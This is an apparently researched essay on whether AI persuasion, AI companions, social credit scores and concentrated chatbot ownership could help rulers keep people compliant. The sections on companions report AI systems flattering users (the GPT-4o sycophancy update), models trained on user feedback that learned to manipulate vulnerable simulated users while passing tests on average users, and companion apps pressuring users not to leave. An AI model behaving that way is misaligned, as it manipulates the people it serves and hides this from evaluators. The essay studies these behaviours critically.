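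Tadepalli tries to show from the 2026 results that AI-generated adverts did not work. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on them, and Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that. If the adverts had worked, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weak evidence, because polls can miss for many reasons and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the adverts. The failure of AI-made adverts is also a poor guide to how well AI persuades people in conversation. Still, the result counts against any claim that AI adverts gave Republicans an overwhelming advantage.

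### What the sceptics may be missing

One reply is that campaigns have only just begun to use AI for conversations. Simon and Altay wrote about elections in 2023 and 2024, before most of the AI texting companies' growth, so those elections may not predict later ones. But better models will not by themselves make people pay attention to politics. The sceptics' main argument would weaken if voters came to rely on assistants for political information all year, as some already do on Election Day.

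Small effects are also hard to detect. In a simple comparison of two groups, researchers would need about 157,000 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point shift in an evenly divided vote. The main comparison in the basic income experiment used 2,566 people in total. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of one short partisan article or video could last up to a week, but they calculated that an experiment on how repeated doses add up would need an unrealistic number of participants.

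So the lack of visible effects in elections does not show that AI had none. It is still some evidence against large effects, because a technology that could move a whole electorate by ten points would be hard to overlook.

Competition between persuaders is a more serious complication. If two campaigns each reach 2 per cent of voters and move them equally in opposite directions, the total doesn't change, although each campaign would have gained 0.42 points if the other had done nothing. A small net effect can therefore hide two larger ones. Parties are also starting to compete over how ordinary chatbots describe them. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that found Republicans had an advantage on economic policy because the chatbots gave a more coherent account of their case. According to the study, a party can improve its position by describing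 an issue consistently in its campaign material, official records and media coverage.

A ruler who controls the news has no such rival, and Simon and Altay say that autocracies are not their focus. We can learn little about this case from the advertising experiments, which measure the effect of a few more messages on voters who already hear plenty from both sides. Even a ruler with a monopoly would struggle to get attention, because people who find politics boring will not ask an official chatbot about it. But in Guriev and Treisman's theory, the ruler mainly needs to keep the informed elite's warnings from reaching everyone else. An assistant can help by leaving those warnings out of its answers, without having to start a political conversation or win an argument, and users who sense the bias may have no other assistant to turn to.

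## Can attachment to an AI companion be used as political leverage?

Some people would keep using a politically slanted chatbot even if they could switch to another, because they have grown fond of it. In principle, whoever runs the chatbot could use that fondness for political ends. Experiments show that people confide in AI systems and can become attached to them within weeks. But nobody has shown that attachment makes people more willing to change their politics, and there is no public evidence that any government has used AI companions for this purpose.

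The worry depends on several steps, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People confide in an AI | Shown in experiments |
| They become attached to it and rely on it | Shown in experiments, with modest average effects |
| Attachment makes them give its views more weight | Conjecture, with mixed indirect evidence |
| Emotional pressure delays them when they try to leave | Shown only for commercial tactics |
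| They find losing it painful | Shown in experiments and after companies changed their products |
| They give up an opinion or a political act to keep it | Conjecture |

### Confiding and becoming attached

The most informative trial of attachment comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of a freely available language model to make it act more or less eager for a relationship. The most eager version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user's life, while the least eager was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions and to one of two topics, personal matters or British policy. Participants talked to the model for five to ten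 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions felt better understood than those who talked to the relationship-avoiding ones, by 10 points on a 100-point scale. They were also 6 points sadder when conversations ended and relied on the AI more, by less than 3 points. Participants were comfortable sharing personal information with every version, giving an average rating of 68 out of 100.

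In the first session of the month, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but sadness at parting had grown. About 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that when a relationship-seeking AI discusses personal matters, one extra person in every 11 develops this pattern.

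A moderately relationship-seeking version produced the most attachment, and the most intense one put people off. The typical model that companies released in 2025 was somewhat less relationship-seeking than the moderate version.

The subject of conversation affected reliance more than the AI's manner did. People who discussed personal matters relied on the AI almost 9 points more than those who discussed policy. This makes attachment harder to use politically, because trust built while discussing a divorce may not carry over to a conversation about taxes.

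People can grow closer to a chatbot even when it has no specially designed personality. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants felt a little closer to it after each session, disclosed more and became more willing to take its advice. Giving the chatbot a memory or a personal profile did not speed up the growth in closeness. By the end, people were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the researchers could not compare participants with people who didn't.

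Strong dependence seems to be uncommon among ordinary users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI in which researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. After the first week, average emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who used it longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as the other way round. For the same amount of use, people who heard an emotionally expressive voice were slightly less dependent than those who typed.

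Even if attachment to an AI companion never changed anybody's mind, a ruler could use what people confide in it to target propaganda. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk by Gausen about research at the UK AI Security Institute, describes games with 16,000 people who had good reason to keep information from an AI. The AI systems were better than humans at getting them to reveal it.

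### How training for approval produces flattery

An AI companion can come to flatter its users without anyone intending it, because developers train models to produce the answers that score best. If users' approval contributes to the score, the model learns to write what users approve of, and people often like being told they are right.

In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made GPT-4o flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had been limiting flattery.

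OpenAI did not routinely test its models for flattery, and the people who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company trusted the favourable numbers and released the update, then withdrew it within days.

Training can also teach a model to treat some users worse than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports an experiment in which models were trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. The experiment shows that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would, because real users are more varied than simulated ones. A test on average users could therefore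 miss the problem.

Milder flattery is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues tested models on 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them.

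Competition for users may make this worse. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels. Of these people, 54.6 per cent preferred to continue with the flattering one, and they were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that a relationship-seeking AI is most appealing at the start, so a developer that trains on brief trials will overestimate how much people want such an AI in the long run.

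### Does attachment make people easier to persuade?

Gausen suggests that an AI might use the rapport it has built with someone to persuade them more effectively. But Gausen's team studied persuasion and relationship-seeking in separate trials, so their results do not show whether relationship-seeking makes an AI more persuasive.

Some indirect evidence suggests that attachment to an AI companion could be used as political leverage. In an experiment from a preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either flattered them or did not. Compared with the other participants, those who were flattered rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends on a 7-point scale. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

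Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, and others didn't talk to an AI. People with the flattering AI were more inclined to act on its advice than people with the neutral or challenging one. By the end, they were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their contact with other people, rating it 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

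That drop could matter politically, because friends and relatives are often the people who challenge a one-sided story. But the drop was small, and the flattered group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did. A ruler hoping to isolate citizens from their families would need a much stronger effect.

Other evidence suggests warmth may not help at all. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, showed 407 people a fictional city's plan for flood barriers, along with experts' advice to set aside a budget for its risks. An AI then argued against the experts. Adding praise, friendly greetings and emojis made the AI less persuasive, and the most persuasive version had a neutral tone and did not mention the person's background. In every version, most of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the AI's argument.

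Emojis in a single session do little to simulate a relationship, so this experiment provides little evidence about attachment. It does show that people may side with an AI against experts without feeling any bond with it, which leaves less room for a bond to increase the AI's influence.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* found that long familiarity with a chatbot did not make its hidden arguments effective. This is the closest field evidence available, but the chatbot was a general assistant rather than a companion, and it seldom raised its political argument.

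A flattering companion wins trust by agreeing with its user, but a ruler who wants to convert opponents needs it to disagree with them. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people felt less understood by the AI that challenged their views. Flattery may be more useful for keeping supporters loyal. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which one conversation with a flattering AI left people with more extreme political views. A trusted companion might also influence people on questions they had not yet thought about, since it would not have to contradict them.

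Some users have reservations about giving AI a role in politics. *Digital Companionship* (2025) surveyed and interviewed highly engaged users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika. One 23-year-old man suggested that AI might be better than humans at choosing candidates, but other users worried about the biases of algorithms and developers. Many thought citizenship and government should remain human, even though they had good relationships with chatbots.

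Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to a warm or cold AI for a month, then having both versions argue for the same policy. Kirk and colleagues had most of the setup for such a test, because some of their participants spent a month discussing policy with the different versions. Their main results cover attachment, health and beliefs about AI, but not changes in political opinion.

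Even a strong effect would currently reach few people. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed their participants beforehand, 4 per cent said they used AI daily for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. If companions shifted all daily users by 10 points, average opinion in the country would shift by 0.4 points. The share may well grow, since some reports estimate that up to 70 per cent of American teenagers use AI companions.

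### Pressure at goodbye

Many companion apps earn money from adverts, subscriptions or extra features, so their owners benefit when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps responded when a user said goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said they were leaving, and repeated this 200 times for each app.

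In five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, said that the companion would suffer, or hinted at something the user would miss. Others described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellbeing service called Flourish, never did this, so such pressure is avoidable.

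De Freitas and colleagues interpret the pressure as deliberate exploitation, but we cannot tell from the replies alone who intended it. A company may have asked for such replies, or they could have come from the model's training or from users who create characters on some of these apps.

To see whether the tactics worked, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a polite farewell, 98 seconds if the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, and 42 seconds if it begged them not to leave, saying it existed only for them.

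Curiosity explained much of the effect of the first tactic. Anger also led people to send more messages, often to object to what the chatbot had said. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the extra engagement. Three-quarters of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to go, and many were polite.

A plea that delays someone by 26 seconds has far less influence than one that keeps them home from a protest. The tactics also hurt the company. In a further experiment, people who received them were more likely to say they would stop using the app and speak badly of it, especially if the chatbot had been needy or coercive.

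De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment may underestimate guilt, because people rarely feel responsible for someone they met 15 minutes ago. A person who has confided in the same companion for two years might react differently. No published experiment appears to have tested whether such a person would give up a political activity to avoid hurting or losing the companion.

### Leader cults and youth movements

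People formed one-sided bonds with public figures long before chatbots. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) reports that the researchers Horton and Wohl coined the term "parasocial interaction" for audiences' feelings towards radio and television personalities. Leader cults depended on similar feelings. Soviet citizens saw Stalin's portrait at work and heard him praised on the radio, but very few ever spoke to him. An AI companion, by contrast, can answer its users and remember what they said the day before.

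Party youth movements such as the Soviet Komsomol and the Hitler Youth gave young people friends, trips, uniforms and a path to a career. Members who left could lose their friends and prospects, and the organisers could see who had stopped turning up. A companion app can't reward or punish users in comparable ways unless a government connects it to other parts of their lives.

These older bonds were also public. People at a rally could see thousands of others cheering, which made dissent look hopeless even to those who were only pretending to agree. A private conversation with a companion doesn't show how many others support the ruler, so it would be a poor substitute for a rally if a ruler mainly wanted opponents to feel alone.

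Privacy has other advantages for a ruler. People might tell a companion about the kind of doubts that a young communist had good reason to hide at a Komsomol meeting. A companion can also give each child a different answer that no one else sees, which makes its teaching harder for parents to discover than a youth movement's.

Whoever runs a companion can also change it much more easily than a party can change its heroes. After Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in February 1956, crowds in Tbilisi demonstrated in defence of Stalin's memory, and soldiers fired on them. OpenAI, by contrast, changed ChatGPT's manner over a few days in April 2025. It rewrote the hidden instructions late on a Sunday to reduce the flattery, then restored the earlier model over about 24 hours.

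### When the companion changes

Users sometimes object when a company changes a companion. De Freitas and colleagues report that when Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users responded with something like grief. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports that people could experience the sudden withdrawal of a model as betrayal, or even as the death of someone irreplaceable. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which is about teenagers, attributes part of this distress to continuity. Shared memories make the companion feel like the same being from one day to the next, so memory lapses and interruptions hurt.

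Users are attached to the companion, not to the company or government behind it, so a political operator who clumsily changed its personality could turn its most devoted users into opponents. A slight political slant that kept the familiar voice and memories would be harder to notice, but nobody has tested how users would respond to one.

A threat to remove an AI companion would carry more weight with a lonely person who benefits from it, because losing it would harm them. The evidence for such benefits is mixed. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which companions relieved loneliness by making people feel heard. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood immediately after conversations, but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health after a month. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship to lower wellbeing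 through less human contact, but it followed people's own choices, so it can't establish the cause as firmly as a randomised trial could.

China has restricted these relationships. A central government policy that took effect in July 2026 banned AI services "that lead to emotional dependence", according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). That month, *China wrestling with AI limits as tech gets more human-like* (2026) reported that Doubao, the country's most popular chatbot, would stop letting people talk to customised characters. Users mourned in public. One woman from Tianjin wrote a memorial to her "AI husband", who had encouraged her every day for two years.

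Slashdot's *Chinese Government Fears AI Might Replace Human Intimacy* (2026) reports that officials feared companions would encourage addiction, deepen loneliness and discourage marriage. Some experts doubt that the restrictions are the right response, according to a BBC report carried in Oslobođenje's *Zabavljanje sa AI partnerima* (2026). A state that can make companies withdraw companions could presumably also make them change what companions say about politics. But the Chinese government, which has extensive control over the country's media, has so far treated emotional dependence on AI as a social problem to reduce.

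## Can points, scores and rewards keep people compliant?

Rewards can get people to do small things that are easy to check, usually for as long as the rewards last, but there is little evidence that they make people loyal. China's experiments with scoring are the best known, but the country has no national score for citizens, and some of its local schemes have mainly benefited people with spare time and good connections. AI could make rewards much cheaper by offering each person only as much as it takes to persuade them, but it could also help people cheat.

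### Turning conduct into points

In a scored incentive, someone observes what people do, converts it into points by a rule, and ties the points to a rank or benefit they want. *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China* (Chen and Grossklags, 2025) describes this as a control loop, because people learn which actions earn points and adjust their behaviour.

Scoring people's behaviour needs very little technology. South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China’s social credit system* describes the work of Yang Qiuyun, an "information gatherer" in a village in Rongcheng, a city on China's east coast. Yang walked round the village with a pen and paper, recording good deeds. One man earned two points for spending eight hours putting up a basketball hoop, and another earned 30 for donating a television worth 3,000 yuan. Two villagers received 10 points each for having a son in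 the army in Tibet. Every month Yang added up the scores on an old calculator and put stars and flags beside people's names on a public board.

The conversion rule is a political choice. At these rates, the television counted for as much as 120 hours of labour, so a rich villager could buy a reputation that a poor one would have to work for weeks to earn.

The city of Rongcheng ran a larger version. It started each of its 740,000 adults with 1,000 points, took away five for a traffic ticket and added 30 for a city-level award, according to a report in the records of the US House of Representatives (2018). Yet after the government had promoted the score for seven years, most people whom the South China Morning Post met in the city centre had not heard of it, so it could not influence their behaviour.

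### What China's social credit system is

The Chinese government does not give every citizen a single score, though many people outside China believe it does. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, which the German research institute updated in 2022, found that such a score was never part of the plan. "Social credit" covers several separate things: blacklists of people and companies that have seriously broken the law, state-run financial credit reports, commercial scores, and schemes run by individual cities. Much of the myth comes from Sesame Credit, a private score that The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* traces to an affiliate of the shopping company Alibaba, which wanted to assess customers with no borrowing history.

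The label confuses people in China too. In *“信用中国”包治所有信用问题？*, a column for the magazine Caixin, Liu Xinhai (2026) warns that people who can't tell these systems apart may complain to the wrong office or pay a swindler who promises to clean their record.

Most of China's social credit system concerns business. By April 2025, the national platform held 80.7 billion records on 180 million business entities, according to Xinhua's *China enhances social credit system to boost high-quality development* (2025). Even companies have no single overall score. The law firm CMS expects one eventually because the government published a plan in April 2026 for a unified evaluation of enterprises.

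The blacklists are coercive, but they affect few people. In 28 model cities, MERICS counted just over 700,000 blacklisted people and companies, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the population. Between 70 and 90 per cent of the entries were for people who could afford to pay court-ordered debts but had not. Officials have also used the lists politically. In Inner Mongolia, they threatened to blacklist parents who withdrew their children from schools that had switched to teaching in Mandarin. The city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid patient.

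The central government has since tried to limit such improvisation. Its March 2025 guidelines, *关于健全社会信用体系的意见*, require a legal basis for any penalty that reduces people's rights or adds to their obligations. Local governments may still evaluate individuals, but only to help decide who gets rewards, and they must not use private information or information unrelated to credit. People can get off a blacklist by correcting what put them on it, but Economic Daily's *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026) says this "repair" changes a record's status without erasing it. The guidelines also call for a national social credit law, which the legislature had not passed as of January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

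### Who scores well

Chen and Grossklags found 56 local systems for scoring individuals in early 2024. The sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas give the most detailed account of one, in a city of a million people to which they gave the pseudonym Meritown. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System* summarises their findings. The city's 2019 regulations contained 124 rules that rewarded behaviour and 265 that punished it. Residents with the top grade could get discounts on heating bills, while those with the bottom grade faced police monitoring.

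A quarter of the offences serious enough to lower someone's grade immediately were political, and two-thirds of those involved petitioning the local government, which is legal. Other rules had strange results, such as letting someone who lost 50 points for abusing a relative earn them back with 300 hours of volunteering.

The city scored its own employees most closely. They could lose points for playing cards at work, and they had to earn bonus points every year to stay eligible for promotion. A ruler who depends on his officials, as La Boétie's tyrant did, might well benefit more from a scheme that disciplines them than from one that rewards the public.

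*Moral Digital Governance on the Ground*, a paper presented in August 2026, analyses 2.4 million participation records from a scheme in a northern Chinese city, along with 135 interviews, to find out who benefits in practice. A small, well-connected group collected the most points. Scores were supposed to reflect civic virtue but depended largely on access to the people who recorded them. The highest scorers were *dama*, middle-aged and older women with plenty of free time and close ties to the organisers. Party members with jobs came second because they had less time. Street cleaners and maintenance workers took part repeatedly but still had scores near zero, mainly because they didn't know the organisers.

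Most residents of cities with voluntary schemes did not join at first. MERICS reports early take-up of about 1.5 per cent in Wuhu, 5 per cent in Xiamen and 15 per cent in Hangzhou. Participation has grown where the benefits are useful. Hangzhou's scheme had more than five million registered users by 2024. Fujian Daily's *《福建省社会信用条例》将于9月16日起施行* (2026) reports that 999,000 people in Xiamen now use their score to receive hospital treatment without paying in advance. That is nearly five times as many as had activated the score when MERICS counted. Officials say the service has saved residents 14 million minutes, or about 14 minutes each. Residents evidently value the convenience, but these figures don't measure their political views.

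Public approval of social credit systems in China looks high. In an online survey of 2,209 people there in 2018, the political scientist Genia Kostka found that 80 per cent approved of the systems and about 1 per cent disapproved. Kostka later argued in *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (2023) that research on such technologies had overlooked a small but significant group of sceptics.

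Public support for China's social credit system depends partly on what people have been told about it. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) reports an experiment with 750 Chinese college students. Reading about the system's potential for repression reduced support, but reading about its benefits for social order did not increase it. This fits Guriev and Treisman's theory of informational autocracy.

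### Studying the leader for points

In January 2019, the Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department released Xuexi Qiangguo, an app whose name means "study to make the country strong" and puns on Xi Jinping's surname. It had more than 180 million users by June 2020, according to Liang, Chen and Zhao (2021). Users earn points by reading articles, watching videos of Xi's speeches and answering quizzes. Lu and Xu (2020), who interviewed 28 active users, describe a daily progress report and a group leaderboard.

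Hong Kong Free Press (2019) found that some users had felt pressured to install the app and others hoped it would help their careers. An article reposted in Actipedia's *Xuexi Qiangguo* notes that the app topped Apple's Chinese download chart despite an average rating of 2.7 stars out of five. State employees had been "encouraged" to use it, and sometimes to compete for the highest score, which helps explain the downloads. Party apps have since become harder to avoid. University of Cologne's *The iron fist in a digital glove* (2025) describes how members also use them to pay their dues and request leave.

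The designers expected cheating, and MCLC's *Dawn of the little red phone* explains that the app could detect when someone had read only the first paragraph or switched to something else. But Mai's *Mao Zedong's 'little red book' gets modern twist with mobile app* reported that within weeks many users had found ways round the checks. *Dawn of the little red phone* also describes software that collected the points automatically.

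No public study shows that using the app changes anyone's opinion of Xi, but it may still be useful to the party. Even if he doesn't believe the articles, an employee who spends half an hour a day earning points has shown that he will do as he is told, and his colleagues have seen him do it.

### Small rewards at scale

Research on nudges gives a better idea of what mild incentives can achieve. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options or significantly changing what they cost, as when a tax office sends a simpler letter or a reminder. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, by two American nudge units, teams that test nudges for government agencies.

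The average nudge raised the share of people doing the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points in journal studies, but by only 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, and small studies produce more of them by chance. The nudge units reported all their trials, so their figure is a much better guide to what a government should expect.

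A gain of 1.4 percentage points is worth having if a letter costs almost nothing. In a city of a million adults, 14,000 more people would pay a bill on time. But a ruler who is losing public support needs a much larger effect, and paying a bill is easier than supporting a government one dislikes.

Gamification, the use of points, badges and leaderboards outside games, has a similar weakness. *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Katherine Milkman and colleagues, 2021) tested 54 four-week programmes, many of which used small rewards, on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45 per cent of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9 and 27 per cent. Only 8 per cent had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. These people had joined a gym and presumably wanted to exercise, so a government rewarding people for something they dislike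 should expect the habit to fade at least as fast.

### What AI could add

Most schemes offer everyone the same reward, which wastes money on people who would have complied for less. Suppose a ruler wants 1,000 people to attend rallies. The smallest reward each would accept depends on how much they mind the lost time, the boredom or acting against their conscience. These minimums are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and anyone offered at least their minimum will attend.

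A uniform reward of 8 wins over the 800 people whose cost of complying is 8 or less, and the ruler pays 800 × 8 = 6,400. If an AI system can estimate each person's cost from their messages, purchases and past behaviour, the ruler can offer each of the same 800 people exactly their own cost. These costs average 4, so he pays 800 × 4 = 3,200, half as much. With the original budget, he could win over all 1,000 people for 5,000 and have 1,400 left.

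AI could also reduce the work of observing people. Yang told the newspaper that scoring the village left her no time to farm. A language model could read reports, summarise video or question people about what they had studied. When MERICS examined China's local schemes, they still relied on human reports and Excel worksheets. Chen and Grossklags found that some cities now claim to use complex models that update scores in real time, but none of the four places they studied in detail disclosed how much weight it gave to each kind of behaviour.

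The bill is halved only if the estimates are perfect. If each estimate may be off by up to 1 in either direction, about half the people offered their estimated cost will find the offer too low and stay at home. The ruler can win them back by adding 1 to every offer, which brings the bill to about 4,000. If the estimates may be off by as much as 4, winning everyone means adding 4 to every offer, which adds 3,200 to the halved bill and eliminates the saving.

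People would also learn to mislead the system. Under personalised rewards, a loyal citizen with a cost of 1 receives 1, while a grumbling neighbour with a cost of 8 receives 8, so the loyal citizen has a reason to start grumbling too. If all 800 passed as having a cost of 8, the ruler would be paying 6,400 again, and his supporters would have learned to sound like opponents. Even if nobody pretended, his keenest supporters would resent being paid the least.

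A perfectly tailored reward also leaves people with less to lose if the ruler falls. They only break even, whereas under the uniform reward they receive 3,200 more than attending costs them, and most come out ahead. By tailoring the reward, the ruler gives up the protection that La Boétie's tyrant got from sharing his plunder.

### Faked compliance and lost goodwill

Scores go wrong when people can raise them without doing what the scorer wants. China's central authorities, for example, score cities on their social credit work. Under the 2026 criteria, set out in the Huanan government's *《城市信用监测预警指标（2026年版）》责任分工*, a city earns one point for each of five national policy documents that it reposts on an official website. A city can therefore collect all five points without applying any of the policies. AI may make such problems worse, because a model that can mark essays on the leader's speeches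 could also write them for the people being scored.

Rewards can also drive out support that people would have given freely, which economists call crowding out. In *The Cost of Price Incentives*, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste facility nearby. About half said yes, but only about a quarter did when the same people were offered compensation. Apparently, some had seen acceptance as a civic duty, and the offer of money made them see it as a bad bargain or a bribe.

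Rewards can crowd out goodwill only where some exists. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in a review of 128 experiments, found that expected rewards such as money reduced people's interest in tasks they had enjoyed, but not in dull ones. If few people read party speeches for pleasure, the app had little effect on their enjoyment. A popular ruler risks more by paying supporters to attend a rally, because they might have come without pay. Paying them also makes turnout a worse measure of support, because neither the ruler nor anyone watching can tell who came from conviction.

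### When a reward becomes a threat

Some cities outside China also reward approved behaviour. In 2022, Bologna in Italy introduced an app that rewards residents for "virtuous" conduct. A resident who ignores such an app misses out on its rewards. The British innovation foundation Nesta described two Chinese cities' voluntary scores as a government version of a loyalty scheme, but observed that "the low score is the punishment itself", because it shuts people out of the benefits.

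An offer can become a threat with the same wording if people lose other ways to get what it provides. Judged against the moral baseline, Xiamen's deferred hospital payments are an inducement as long as anyone can still pay at the desk. They would become a threat if hospitals stopped treating people without a good score. China's requirement of a legal basis for penalties may give people little protection, because officials could describe the change as limiting a reward.

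In 2017, Venezuela's government introduced the "fatherland card", which it used to distribute subsidised food and cash bonuses during a severe economic crisis. During the 2018 presidential election, the ruling party set up "red points" near polling stations, where voters could scan their cards in the hope of a prize. Although the ballot was secret and the prize was nominally a gift, a family that relied on the subsidised food could reasonably fear losing it if nobody scanned its card.

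Jobs can also keep people compliant. Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi (2014), in *Political Machines at Work*, surveyed Russian employers and workers around the 2011 parliamentary election. Just under a quarter of employers had tried to mobilise their staff politically, and employers were more likely to target workers who depended heavily on them. Those workers had the most to lose by refusing, so an employer could influence them without offering anything extra.

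Rulers have a financial reason to move from rewards to threats. Suppose the ruler in the earlier example charges all 1,000 people a tax of 8 and refunds it to those who attend the rally. Attending is still worth 8 more than staying at home, so the same 800 people turn up. The ruler now collects 1,600 from the 200 who refused, instead of paying out 6,400.

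## What happens when a few organisations run the assistants people rely on?

An AI assistant can influence politics without anyone running a campaign, because every answer involves choosing what to mention or leave out, which sources to trust and sometimes what to recommend. Governments and owners already affect those choices. There is much less evidence on how much the resulting slant changes what users think.

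Roughly one in five American adults uses chatbots to search for information. This follows from a Pew Research Center survey, cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), in which about half of adults used chatbots and about 42 per cent of those users searched for information with them. These people have chosen to ask, so the organisations that run the chatbots don't have to win their attention first.

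Before the 2026 primary for mayor of Los Angeles, a liberal Democrat asked Claude how she could help stop a Republican, Spencer Pratt, from finishing in the top two. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of a city council member, Nithya Raman. That answer could help Bass even if Anthropic had no opinion of her.

An owner or a government can affect an assistant's answers through the text the model learns from, its later training, the operator's hidden instructions, the sources the assistant looks up, and the law.

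### The text a model learns from

Governments that control their media also produce some of the text that language models learn from. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a public collection of training text with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected, including some from the study app Xuexi Qiangguo. More than 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of the material in the training data.

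The researchers tested the effect of such text by giving extra training to Llama 2, an older model that anyone can download. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The original model described China as an autocracy, but after 64,000 scripted articles the retrained model called it a democracy. Training on other Chinese-language text also made the answers more favourable to the government, but less strongly.

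Outsiders can't repeat that experiment on commercial models, so Waight and colleagues compared the models' answers in Chinese and in English. Research assistants, who did not know which was which, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answers about China more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. On other subjects, the figure was about 50 per cent. The team also studied 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This result is only a correlation, but together with the training experiment it makes a strong case. The researchers think the influence has so far been unintentional, since these governments were writing for people.

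Governments may now have a reason to publish text aimed at AI systems. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined the state-media pages in a large collection of English web text. The share from outlets under government editorial control, as opposed to independent public broadcasters, rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Much of the recent rise came from independent publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. State media of every kind still made up only 0.19 per cent of the English pages in 2025, but their share is far higher in some less common languages and reaches 17.8 per cent in Uyghur.

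Developers can filter this material out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European open model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda from its training text, arguing that Russian law suppresses the opposing views that would otherwise balance it. Their argument is reasonable, but the filter is also a political choice, and most of the model's users will never know about it.

### Later training and hidden instructions

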